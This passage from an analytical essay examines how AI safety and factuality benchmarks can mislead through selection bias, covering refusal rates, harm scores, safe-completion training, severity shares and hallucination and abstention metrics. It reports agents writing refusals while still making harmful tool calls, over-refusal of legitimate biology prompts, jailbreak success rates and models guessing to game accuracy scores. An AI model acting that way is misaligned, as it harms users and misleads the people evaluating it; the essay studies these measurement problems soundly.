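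harm from refused runs: 0.295 − 0.130 = 0.165

Runs that the judge had labelled as refusals accounted for 16.5 of the 29.5 points, or 56% of the measured harm. The average harm per refused run was about 0.195 (0.165 / 0.845). An evaluator who had assumed that refused runs had zero harm would have published a harm score of 13.0%.

This can happen because a refusal at any point marks the whole run as refused, while the rubric still gives credit for the steps already taken. But a run can earn partial credit without hurting anyone, as when an agent searches the dark web for a forger and then stops. An average of 0.195 could come from many runs that stopped after a harmless first step or from a smaller number that nearly finished.

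Opus is the extreme case. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused runs account for about 36% of the harm score under forced tool calls by the same calculation, and essentially none when there was no attack.

Tur and colleagues sort runs into four levels: the agent refuses at once, starts and then refuses, tries and fails, or completes the harmful task. Human annotators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused at once in 18.8% of runs and started before refusing in 45.1%, so about seven in ten of its refusals came after it had begun the task.

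A model can also write a refusal and act anyway. Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the web-tool calls that their seven models made on harmful requests. Their tool could only read pages, but if it had sent money, the refusal would have come too late to stop the payment.

### What a refusal rate says about harm

Models with very different refusal rates can have similar harm scores, so a low refusal rate is not a reliable sign of high harm. With no attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 0.8% of the public AgentHarm tasks and GPT-4o mini refused 22.0%, yet their harm scores were 62.2% and 62.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more willing but less competent. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared its logs with those of GPT-4o and found that it invented inputs for its tools more often and recovered less well from the resulting errors.

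The gap between willingness and harm is wider in SafeArena, where the tasks are harder for the agents. GPT-4o refused 30.2% of the harmful tasks and completed 22.8%. Llama-3.2-90B refused fewer (14.0%) but also completed fewer (about 11%), mostly because it was bad at using websites. It completed only about 8% of the safe tasks.

Tur and colleagues try to allow for this with a normalised safety score. They take only the pairs in which the agent completed the safe task, and report the share in which it didn't complete the harmful one. By this measure Llama (34.0) is barely safer than GPT-4o (31.7). But the adjustment brings back selection, because each agent's successes determine which pairs count, and GPT-4o completed about four times as many safe tasks as Llama. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 55.0 also seems inconsistent with the completion rates in the same article. It completed 53 safe tasks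 and 19 harmful ones, so its score should be at least 64.

A low refusal rate can be a good sign if the requests are legitimate. *RefusalBench* (2026) put identical prompts about biological research to 19 models, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts included borderline and dual-use ones, whose answers could serve both ordinary research and misuse. A model that refuses few of these prompts may simply be useful to biologists. To test whether a model would refuse anything, the study added 15 prompts that a model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those.

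A high refusal rate can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how well a model does the harmful tasks it accepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the public AgentHarm tasks with no attack, but averaged 91.0% of the available harm credit on the 39 it accepted. Llama-3.1 405B refused 91.2% and averaged 33.2% on the rest. Claude's average was nearly three times as high, though the refusal rates were only six points apart.

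This matters because criminals don't pick their requests at random from a benchmark. A fraudster who finds one kind of request that the agent accepts can send it repeatedly. The 13.5% harm score describes the benchmark's mix of requests, and the 91.0% score among answered requests is a better estimate for that fraudster's requests.

But ranking models by their non-refusal harm score would be misleading. With no attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest non-refusal harm score of the fifteen models, above Mistral Large 2's 83.0%. Mistral refused only 1.1% of the tasks, however, and its harm score across all tasks was 82.2%, six times Claude's.

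SafeArena shows a milder version of the same contrast. Among runs the agent didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 17% of the harmful tasks and Qwen-2-VL-72B completed 22%. Among all runs, the figures were 6.2% and 22.2%. Most of the difference in harm between these two agents came from refusals, which the first comparison leaves out.

A larger study suggests that refusing and doing harm are partly separate traits. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that infers hidden traits from answers to individual questions. Refusal strictness, truthfulness and what they call contextual harm together explained most of the differences between models. Because strictness was only one of three factors, a refusal rate alone is probably not a fair summary of a model's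 safety.

### Harm after a tool call

An evaluator can also condition on something the model does before it answers, such as calling a tool. Nawal and colleagues report a 100% harm rate for Mistral-7B after it calls the web tool, but they observed only 23 such calls. Even if chance were the only source of error, 23 out of 23 would be compatible with a true rate of about 85%.

More importantly, the rate leaves out the replies Mistral-7B gave without calling the tool, which include 176 of its 199 harmful replies. Across all requests, Mistral-7B ranked third for harm, behind Mistral-Nemo-12B (78.7%) and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B (69.6%).

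Mistral-7B's few calls also affect the study's headline figure. The average harm rate after a call was 74.5% across the seven models, with every model weighted equally, so Mistral-7B's 23 calls count as much as Mistral-Nemo-12B's roughly 266. Without Mistral-7B, the average would be 70.3%.

Nawal and colleagues recommend scoring both replies with a tool call and replies without one. They warn that otherwise a model can improve its score just by calling the tool less often.

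### Safety scores in late 2026

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* reports AgentHarm results for newer models used as agents without added safeguards. Their harm scores range from 21.7% for GPT-5.1 to 77.0% for Qwen3-32B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 55.7%. We can't tell from a harm score alone whether GPT-5.1 scored lower because it refused more tasks or because it did them less well. The first explanation is more plausible for such a capable model, but we would need its refusal rate to confirm that.

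Other public trackers focus on how often safeguards fail. Gray Swan, one of the organisations behind AgentHarm, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with chemical or biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates include every attempt, so they avoid the bias from dropping refusals.

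*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on December 1. The index combines five evaluations. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis includes the harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. If refusals had, say, two-thirds of the weight in an ordinary average, such a model would score 67, while one that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93.

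Because every request counts, a model can't raise its score by answering selectively. The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, which makes the borderline cases in RefusalBench less of a concern. But its two inputs are rates of refusing or answering, and neither measures how harmful an answer is. Two models that each answer 5% of the harmful requests get the same credit for refusals, even if one gives generalities and the other gives working instructions. The score also depends on how graders treat a model that has learned to give safe partial help instead of refusing.

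In FORTRESS, one of the tests that the index adapts, Scale Labs pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one. It publishes separate scores for the risk in what a model writes and for how often the model refuses the harmless prompts. Its graders use a rubric written for each prompt, so they can mark a vague answer differently from a set of working instructions.

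## Helpfulness and severity after a change in safety training

In 2025 OpenAI began training its models to give safe partial help in many cases where they would previously have refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports that it made answers more helpful and unsafe answers less severe. The paper measures helpfulness only among safe responses and severity only among unsafe ones. Both measures are open to selection bias because the training changes which responses are safe.

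### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to comply fully with requests that look acceptable and decline those that don't. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle this can be with two requests for the same electrical details for setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, which had this kind of training, gave a full answer with a parts list when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it was worded more bluntly.

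Safe-completion training judges the response instead. GPT-5, trained this way, declined to give the figures even for the engineering version. It pointed the user to fireworks safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses and the training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The reward for each response is

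r = h × s

where *s* is safety, from 0 for a severe or definite breach of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance, and *h* is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high *h* indirectly, for example by suggesting a lawful alternative.

In an example with invented values, full instructions for something dangerous might get h = 1 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for the same reward. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to write the overview.

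Every response gets a reward during training, so none is left out. If *s* could only be 0 or 1, the average reward would be a score over all responses, with unsafe ones counted as zero. In their evaluation, Yuan and colleagues instead report the share of responses that are safe and, separately, the helpfulness of the safe ones.

### Two pairs of models

Their controlled experiment compares two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions have the same architecture and amount of safety training and differ only in the kind of safety training, so differences in their behavior are good evidence about the method. The researchers also compare o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models OpenAI released publicly. These also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety training.

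The evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. Each model answered each prompt four times, giving roughly 36,000 responses per model. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour. The rest involved hate, sexual content or sensitive information.

AI graders did most of the scoring. They sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, dual-use and malicious, and labelled each response safe or unsafe under the content policy. They also rated the helpfulness of each safe response, giving 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety education, 3 for a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 for a full answer. Refusals count as safe, so they stay in the helpfulness average, which excludes only unsafe responses.

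In the controlled experiment, the new training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. "Helpfulness given safe output" rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was more helpful than o3 by this measure on all three kinds of prompt. Its share of safe responses was higher by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

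### Helpfulness among safe responses

Yuan and colleagues leave unsafe responses out of the helpfulness average so that a model gets no credit for helping a criminal. The aim is sensible, but this exclusion can change the average even when the answers that were already safe stay the same.

Suppose an old model gives 80 safe responses to 100 dual-use prompts, and those responses average 3.2 for helpfulness. A new model gives the same 80 responses but replaces ten of the unsafe ones with safety advice that scores 2. Helpfulness given safe output falls to (80 × 3.2 + 10 × 2) / 90, or 3.07, although the only change is that ten unsafe responses became safe.

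In this example the selection biases the comparison against the new training, so the small gain on dual-use prompts may be an underestimate. On malicious prompts the selection could favor the new training, because most safe responses there are likely to be refusals with low scores, and a newly safe response that offers a good alternative would raise the average.

Selection probably doesn't explain the gain of more than a point on malicious prompts, though. Suppose each model is unsafe on 10 of 100 prompts, with no overlap between the two sets. Each model's average then covers 90 safe responses, 80 of them to prompts that both models handled safely. On a scale from 1 to 4, the other ten responses can shift each average by at most 10/90 × 3, or 0.33, so selection can account for at most 0.67 points of the gain. This limit would be higher if the models were unsafe more often. Much of the gain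 probably comes from better refusals, since a model that used to refuse flatly and now refuses with an explanation and a useful alternative goes from 1 to 3.

The helpfulness of an unsafe response can be measured, unlike the quality of an answer that a model never wrote. The helpfulness grader was even instructed to disregard safety. So OpenAI could have compared the two models' helpfulness on only the prompts where both gave safe responses.

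### Severity among unsafe responses

Another grader rated harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. This grader didn't have the content policy, so it could rate a response's harm as negligible even if the response broke the policy.

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were of moderate or high harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. These are percentages of each model's unsafe responses, not of all its responses to the 620 prompts.

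Such a percentage can fall without any reduction in severe failures. In the invented figures below, each model gives 1,000 responses, and "severe" means moderate or high harm.

| Model | Unsafe | Severe | Severe share of unsafe | Severe share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 40 | 40% | 4% |
| New model A | 200 | 40 | 20% | 4% |
| New model B | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2% |
| New model C | 50 | 40 | 80% | 4% |

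Model A has the same 40 severe failures as the old model, plus 100 mild ones in cases where the old model responded safely. It is worse than the old model, yet the share of its failures that are severe has halved, from 40% to 20%. Model B also scores 20%, but it does produce half as much severe harm. Model C makes 50 fewer mild mistakes than the old model and is otherwise unchanged, yet its share of severe failures has doubled to 80%.

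The last column is the unsafe rate multiplied by the share of unsafe responses that are severe. If that share halves, the overall rate of severe responses rises only if the unsafe rate more than doubles.

### Did severe harm fall?

The main text of OpenAI's research summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, carefully states that when the new models make a mistake, their unsafe outputs are less severe than those of refusal-trained models. A chart caption shortens this to "GPT‑5 Thinking makes less severe mistakes than o3." Many readers will take the caption to mean that severe mistakes became rarer, which is a different claim.

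The stronger claim is also true for the biological prompts. GPT-5 Thinking would have produced as many responses of moderate or high harm as o3 only if its unsafe rate were 2.9 times o3's (42.7 / 14.7), and its unsafe rate was lower than o3's. The share of all responses that were unsafe and of moderate or high harm therefore fell by at least 65%.

The same reasoning applies wherever the unsafe rate didn't rise. It clearly didn't rise for dual-use prompts in the controlled experiment, and it didn't rise for any of the three kinds of intent in the comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3.

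Yuan and colleagues also provide a direct check in an appendix chart that uses all responses as the denominator. Each bar's height is a model's unsafe rate, and its segments show how severe the unsafe responses were. They report that this chart also shows a shift from more severe to less severe harm. It would have been the better chart for the main text, because a reader can divide a segment by its bar's height to get the severe share of unsafe responses, but can't recover the overall unsafe rate from the main chart alone.

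Human reviewers also rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. The share of responses rated 0 was 33% lower with the new training in the controlled experiment, and 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. Both comparisons use the share of all responses, so neither depends on first selecting the failures.

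The harder case is malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, on which the model with the new training was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one in the controlled experiment. Yuan and colleagues say in a footnote that the additional failures are "likely lower-severity harms", citing their severity results. But their main severity chart would look just as good for model A in the table above. It also combines malicious prompts on every topic, so it doesn't show the results for illicit behaviour separately. The number of severe responses per thousand malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, reported for each model, would show whether severe failures were more common with the new training.

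OpenAI is probably right about this group anyway, because the regression was small. If the unsafe rate rose by 10%, a 10% fall in the share of unsafe responses that were severe would leave the overall rate of severe failures slightly lower (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). But the model broke the policy more often than before for people who had made their bad intentions clear. Whether fewer severe failures would make up for that depends on how much a mild failure matters.

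### Splitting the results by intent

Reporting benign, dual-use and malicious prompts separately reveals shifts in one group that the overall average could obscure. The training couldn't affect the grouping, because the grader assigned intent from the prompt alone.

It doesn't remove the selection, because within each group the training still affects which responses are unsafe. Even if every response in the table of invented models were an answer to a malicious prompt, model A would look just as misleadingly good.

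The groups are also broad. Yuan and colleagues say their intent classifier leans conservative and labels some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, so the malicious group mixes blunt requests for help with a crime with technical questions that might be innocent. If a new model stops failing on the blunt requests and starts giving slightly too much detail on the technical ones, its failures will be milder because they come from different prompts.

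### Comparing both responses to a prompt

The human reviewers also saw the two models' responses to each prompt side by side, in random order and without the models' names. Three to five people judged each pair. In the controlled experiment, they found the new model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. When comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3, they found GPT-5 Thinking's response more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time.

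These win rates avoid the selection problem because every pair counts, including those with an unsafe response. But a response can win on helpfulness because it explains how to commit a crime. The reviewers therefore also made a "balance" judgement, choosing the response that better combined being helpful with not facilitating harm. Since they considered harm in this judgement, unsafe responses don't need to be discarded. The reviewers preferred the safe-completion models in both comparisons.

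The balance judgement depends on how much weight each reviewer gives to safety, and a reviewer without training in biology may not notice which detail makes an answer dangerous. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better one response is than the other. A model could win 99 comparisons by being slightly more polite and lose the hundredth by giving working instructions for a weapon. So evaluators also need the share of all responses rated clearly unsafe.

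The reviewers' average safety ratings rose by 0.06 points in the controlled experiment and were 0.13 points higher for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. The published standard errors are so small that they seem to have been calculated as if each rating were independent, although several reviewers rated the same response. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger.

### What developers report for newer models

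Developers sometimes mention the severity of failures when a safety score has got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main, the faster model that answers most ChatGPT questions, with its predecessor GPT-4o. The newer model did significantly worse on exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged that they broke the policy but were of low severity. If that was true of every failure, gpt-5-main had no severe failures, so these can't have increased. But OpenAI doesn't give a count or say how severe GPT-4o's failures were.

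Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) similarly labels two small changes in automated safety scores, of 0.10% and 0.11%, "non-egregious". On manual review, the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious. A small net change can hide a rise in severe failures if mild ones fall by about as much. The manual review is more useful, but "overwhelmingly" still allows for a few egregious cases, and a count of egregious cases for both models would be better.

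Other recent reports have the opposite gap. They give rates over every item but don't break them down by severity. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is the share of responses that don't break the policy on a set of deliberately difficult conversations. On gore, this share fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gore scores of all seven models listed are consistent with a test of 65 conversations. If that was the test's size, failures rose from 13 to 19. These figures don't show whether the extra failures were mild.

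OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the last reply, and forecast that the share of replies with disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. Severe cases would then increase unless the proportion of those disallowed replies that were severe fell by at least 29% (1 − 0.05/0.07).

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's next major model, uses a "safe completion rate", again over every item, and counts a plain refusal as a safe completion. A separate chart plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on this trade-off. The chart groups requests by type rather than responses by outcome, so it avoids the selection in "helpfulness given safe output". But it leaves out any safe, useful help in response to harmful requests, which was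 one of the main benefits that Yuan and colleagues wanted to measure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also separates benign requests from harmful ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

Some researchers grade severity for every response. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) pairs each prompt's severity with the response's severity, and rates the response's relevance separately. A stock refusal to a request about a mass shooting gets a severity of 0 and a low relevance score of 1, so it counts as safe but not as a good answer.

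Incomplete or garbled responses should also be counted in the total. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) keeps repetitive and uncertain responses in a fixed denominator, but counts them as neither refusals nor harmful help. A response that gives usable harmful help before it is cut off still counts as harmful.

A fixed denominator also helps when failures are rare. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) supplied the opening words of a model's replies to 200 unsafe prompts. With the opening "I'm sorry", all but seven replies were refusals, and none of those seven was harmful. Zero out of seven is compatible with a true harm rate of about 40% among non-refusals. If none of the 193 refusals was harmful either, zero out of 200 would put the rate across all replies below 2%.

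## Accuracy among the questions a model chose to answer

On a test of factual knowledge, a model that is unsure can decline to answer. Declining at the right moments is a skill, because a user who gets a wrong answer may never think to look the fact up. The choice of which questions to skip is therefore part of what the test measures, not just a flaw in the data. But a single percentage can mix up how much a model knows with how readily it answers.

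### Five ratios from three counts

Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and A the number of abstentions, so the total is N = C + W + A. Researchers compute at least five ratios from these counts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the counts for two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table also includes Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with figures from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test.

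| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 24 | 22 | 5.1 |
| Wrong (W) | 75 | 26 | 19.6 |
| Abstained (A) | 1 | 52 | 75.3 |
| Accuracy over all, C/N | 24% | 22% | 5% |
| Accuracy among attempted, C/(C+W) | 24% | 46% | 21% |
| Wrong over all, W/N | 75% | 26% | 20% |
| Wrong among attempted, W/(C+W) | 76% | 54% | 79% |
| Wrong among not-correct, W/(W+A) | 99% | 33% | 21% |

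Each of the three models ranks first on at least one of these ratios. o4-mini has the highest accuracy over all questions, by two points. gpt-5-thinking-mini has the highest accuracy among attempted questions, almost twice o4-mini's. Claude 3 Haiku gives the fewest wrong answers, but nearly four in five of its answers are wrong, the highest share of the three.

Someone choosing a model has to decide which of three error rates matters. Suppose the model answers C of N questions correctly and W wrongly, and declines the other A. W/N is the share of all questions that give users a wrong answer, and W/(C+W) is the chance that an answer is wrong. W/(W+A) is how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining, among questions it didn't get right.

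"Hallucination rate" can refer to either of two measures. Şenol uses it for W/N, as OpenAI does in its post, while the testing company Artificial Analysis uses it for W/(W+A). For o4-mini, those are 75% and 99%. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the Artificial Analysis rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The figures are consistent if the 88% is a share of the 46% of questions the model didn't get right. That is about 40% of all questions, and 54 minus 40 is close to the model's published score of 13.

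### How two benchmarks keep score

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. An AI grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report C/N as "overall correct" and C/(C+W) as "correct given attempted". They also combine the two in an F-score, the harmonic mean, which simplifies to

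F = 2C / (N + C + W)

In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. Among attempted questions, Claude was more accurate, at 44.5% against about 38.6% for GPT-4o. (The published figure for GPT-4o is 38.0%, which must be an error, since accuracy on attempted questions can't be lower than accuracy on all questions.) GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 against 35.0.

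On SimpleQA, a response that contradicts the reference answer counts as wrong even if the model hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) suggests that counting hedged answers as abstentions instead would work badly. In that study, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Discarding the hedged answers would have removed many correct ones and kept about three-quarters of the wrong ones.

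AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis benchmark, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tell each model to answer only if it is confident. Their grader has a fourth category, partially correct (P), for answers such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. With N now including P, they define

index = 100 × (C − W) / N

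accuracy = C / N

hallucination rate = W / (P + W + A)

Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, while GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39% and 81%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it got wrong, which is 0.26 × 84%, or about 22%, for Claude and 0.81 × 61%, or about 49%, for GPT-5. Leaving partial answers aside, 22/38 (58%) of Claude's answers and 49/88 (56%) of GPT-5's were wrong. Answers from the two models were therefore about equally likely to be wrong, although GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times Claude's.

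The hallucination rate also brings back the selection problem, because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and those differ from model to model. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it did not get right, or 20%. If it instead answered 20 of the skipped questions correctly, the rate would rise to 10 out of 30, or 33%, with no more wrong answers than before.

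On the current leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score (formerly called the index) of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong, and roughly 13% of its full answers are wrong. Yet its hallucination rate is about 57%, because the denominator includes only the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. A small model can get a rate that low by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows.

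### Rewards for guessing and rewards for silence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because training and evaluation reward guessing. OpenAI's post on the paper gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. A guess of September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. A leaderboard that ranks models by C/N therefore gives developers a reason to build models that answer every question. In the table above, o4-mini had higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made nearly three times as many mistakes.

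The alternative, accuracy among attempted questions, has the opposite fault because it rewards a model for leaving questions unanswered. An extra answer raises the expected value of C/(C+W) only if it is more likely to be right than the model's answers so far. Dropping the answers that are less likely to be right than average raises the average, which puts more answers below it. Repeating this to maximize the ratio would leave only the model's surest answer.

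The same calculation works for the other scores. Suppose a model is about to abstain and considers answering instead:

| Score | Answering helps, on average, if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all, C/N | 0 |
| SimpleQA's F-score | half the current F-score |
| AA-Omniscience index (one point off per error) | 50% |
| Nine points off per error | 90% |
| Accuracy among attempted, C/(C+W) | the current accuracy among attempted |
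| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | never helps |

The nine-point penalty comes from Wei and colleagues, who suggest choosing a penalty to suit the use. With a penalty of *w* points per error, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). They note that none of the models they tested would have scored above zero with *w* = 9, because none was right on 90% of the questions it attempted.

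OpenAI wants benchmarks to penalise errors more heavily than abstentions, or to give partial credit for admitting uncertainty. It argues that the main benchmarks have to change, because adding one hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of others count only correct answers.

Whoever designs these scores still has to decide how many points an abstention earns. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every AA-Omniscience question would score zero and rank fourth out of the 36 they tested. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstention one of three possible points, so a model that never answered would get a third of the raw points.

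Combining two ratios can even penalize a model for answering more questions correctly. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the overall index from Artificial Analysis gives 10% of its weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the non-hallucination rate. Suppose the index simply adds the two with those weights, and a model has roughly Claude Fable 5.2's results, with 79 answers right, 12 wrong and 9 blank out of 100. Turning one blank into a correct answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy. But it also raises the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among those wrong or blank, from 12/21 to 12/20. That subtracts 0.14 points, so the model's score falls by about 0.04.

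### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline some cases. Its two basic measures are coverage, (C+W)/N, and selective risk, W/(C+W). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) notes that selective risk is undefined for a model that always abstains, because it would be zero divided by zero.

A *risk–coverage curve* plots the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered. The evaluator gets an answer and a confidence rating for every question, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If the ratings help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the error rate tends to rise with coverage. The curve uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter much that models overstate their confidence,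 as Wei and colleagues found they consistently do.

Suppose model A answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 4 wrong, while model B answers 80 and gets 16 wrong. Their risks, or error rates on the questions they answered, are 10% and 20%, but these figures don't show which model is better at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. That depends on how many errors are among B's 40 most confident answers. If there are only 2, B's risk at A's coverage is 5% and B is better there, but if there are 8, its risk is 20% and A is better.

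If two models attempt the same number of questions, the one with more correct answers has fewer wrong ones, so all five ratios in the first table rank the models the same way despite their different denominators. The ranking may change at another level of coverage because the curves can cross, so an evaluator who doesn't know how cautious users want the model to be should publish the whole curve.

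Even at equal coverage, one model may have answered easier questions than the other. Comparing their accuracy is still fair if the evaluator wants to know which system's answers to trust, since that depends partly on how well each system selects questions to answer. But the comparison doesn't show which model would get more answers right on any particular set of questions.

Sometimes one system has both higher coverage and lower risk, so no curve is needed to compare them. Terven and colleagues took candidate answers from one fixed model, Qwen3-14B, and decided which to release using either the model's own estimate that an answer was correct or a selector they had trained for the purpose. On TriviaQA, the trained selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Both methods chose from the same candidates, so the whole gain came from better selection.

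They also scored each system by a rule that makes answering worthwhile only above a stated confidence threshold. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector did better than the model's own estimates but still scored below a system that always abstains. The researchers had trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, and its decisions about when to answer didn't generalize well enough to NQ-Open.

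### Guesses behind the abstentions

None of these measures shows what the model would have said if it hadn't abstained. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in two stages. The model may first answer or say "I don't know", and then it must give its best guess on each question where it abstained. Every question then has an answer to grade, so the researchers can check whether the answers the model withheld were wrong.

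PopQA is a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure people and things. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53.3% of its answers were wrong. When instructed to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions, and 22.0% of its answers were wrong.

The published rates are enough to reconstruct what happened to every 1,000 questions under the second prompt:

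| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 226 | 64 | 290 |
| Withheld, then guessed | 257 | 453 | 710 |
| All | 483 | 517 | 1,000 |

The top row follows from the coverage and the error rate. Zong and colleagues report that the model gave 46.8% of its eventual correct answers in the first stage. It gave 226 correct answers in that stage, so there were 226/0.468, or 483, in all. The other 257 were among the 710 withheld guesses, so about 36% of those were right.

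Counting the guesses, the model was right on 48.3% of the questions, compared with about 45% under the plain prompt. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, so almost all of the fall in the error rate came from answering fewer questions. Permission to abstain removed about 453 wrong answers and 227 right ones per 1,000 questions, compared with the plain prompt. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

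The trade-off can be much worse when a model starts out accurate. The models Şenol tested got about 87% of the questions right when they had to choose an option. When the self-questioning prompt let them abstain, they would have got 68.7% of the questions they skipped right. They abstained at a higher rate on questions they would have got wrong, but still lost about two correct answers for each error they avoided.

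Zong and colleagues summarise the targeting with three numbers, here for GPT-5 mini with permission to abstain:

error capture rate = withheld wrong / all wrong = 0.877

correct-answer retention = answered right / all right = 0.468

J = error capture + retention − 1 = 0.345

J is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 if it withholds both at the same rate. It is useful because a model can get a low error rate by answering very few questions. When Llama 3 8B was allowed to say "I don't know", 12.1% of its answers were wrong, by far the lowest error rate of any method tried on that model. But it answered only 0.2% of the questions, and its J was 0.006.

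I-CALM is a longer prompt that asks the model for its confidence and sets payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. It also lists five principles, such as always telling the truth. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions, and 35.5% of its answers were wrong. The simple permission to abstain gave a lower error rate, 22.0%, but J was higher with I-CALM (0.444 versus 0.345), which means that I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones better. When the request for confidence was removed from I-CALM, the error rate fell to 26%, but coverage fell to 25% and J to 0.30.

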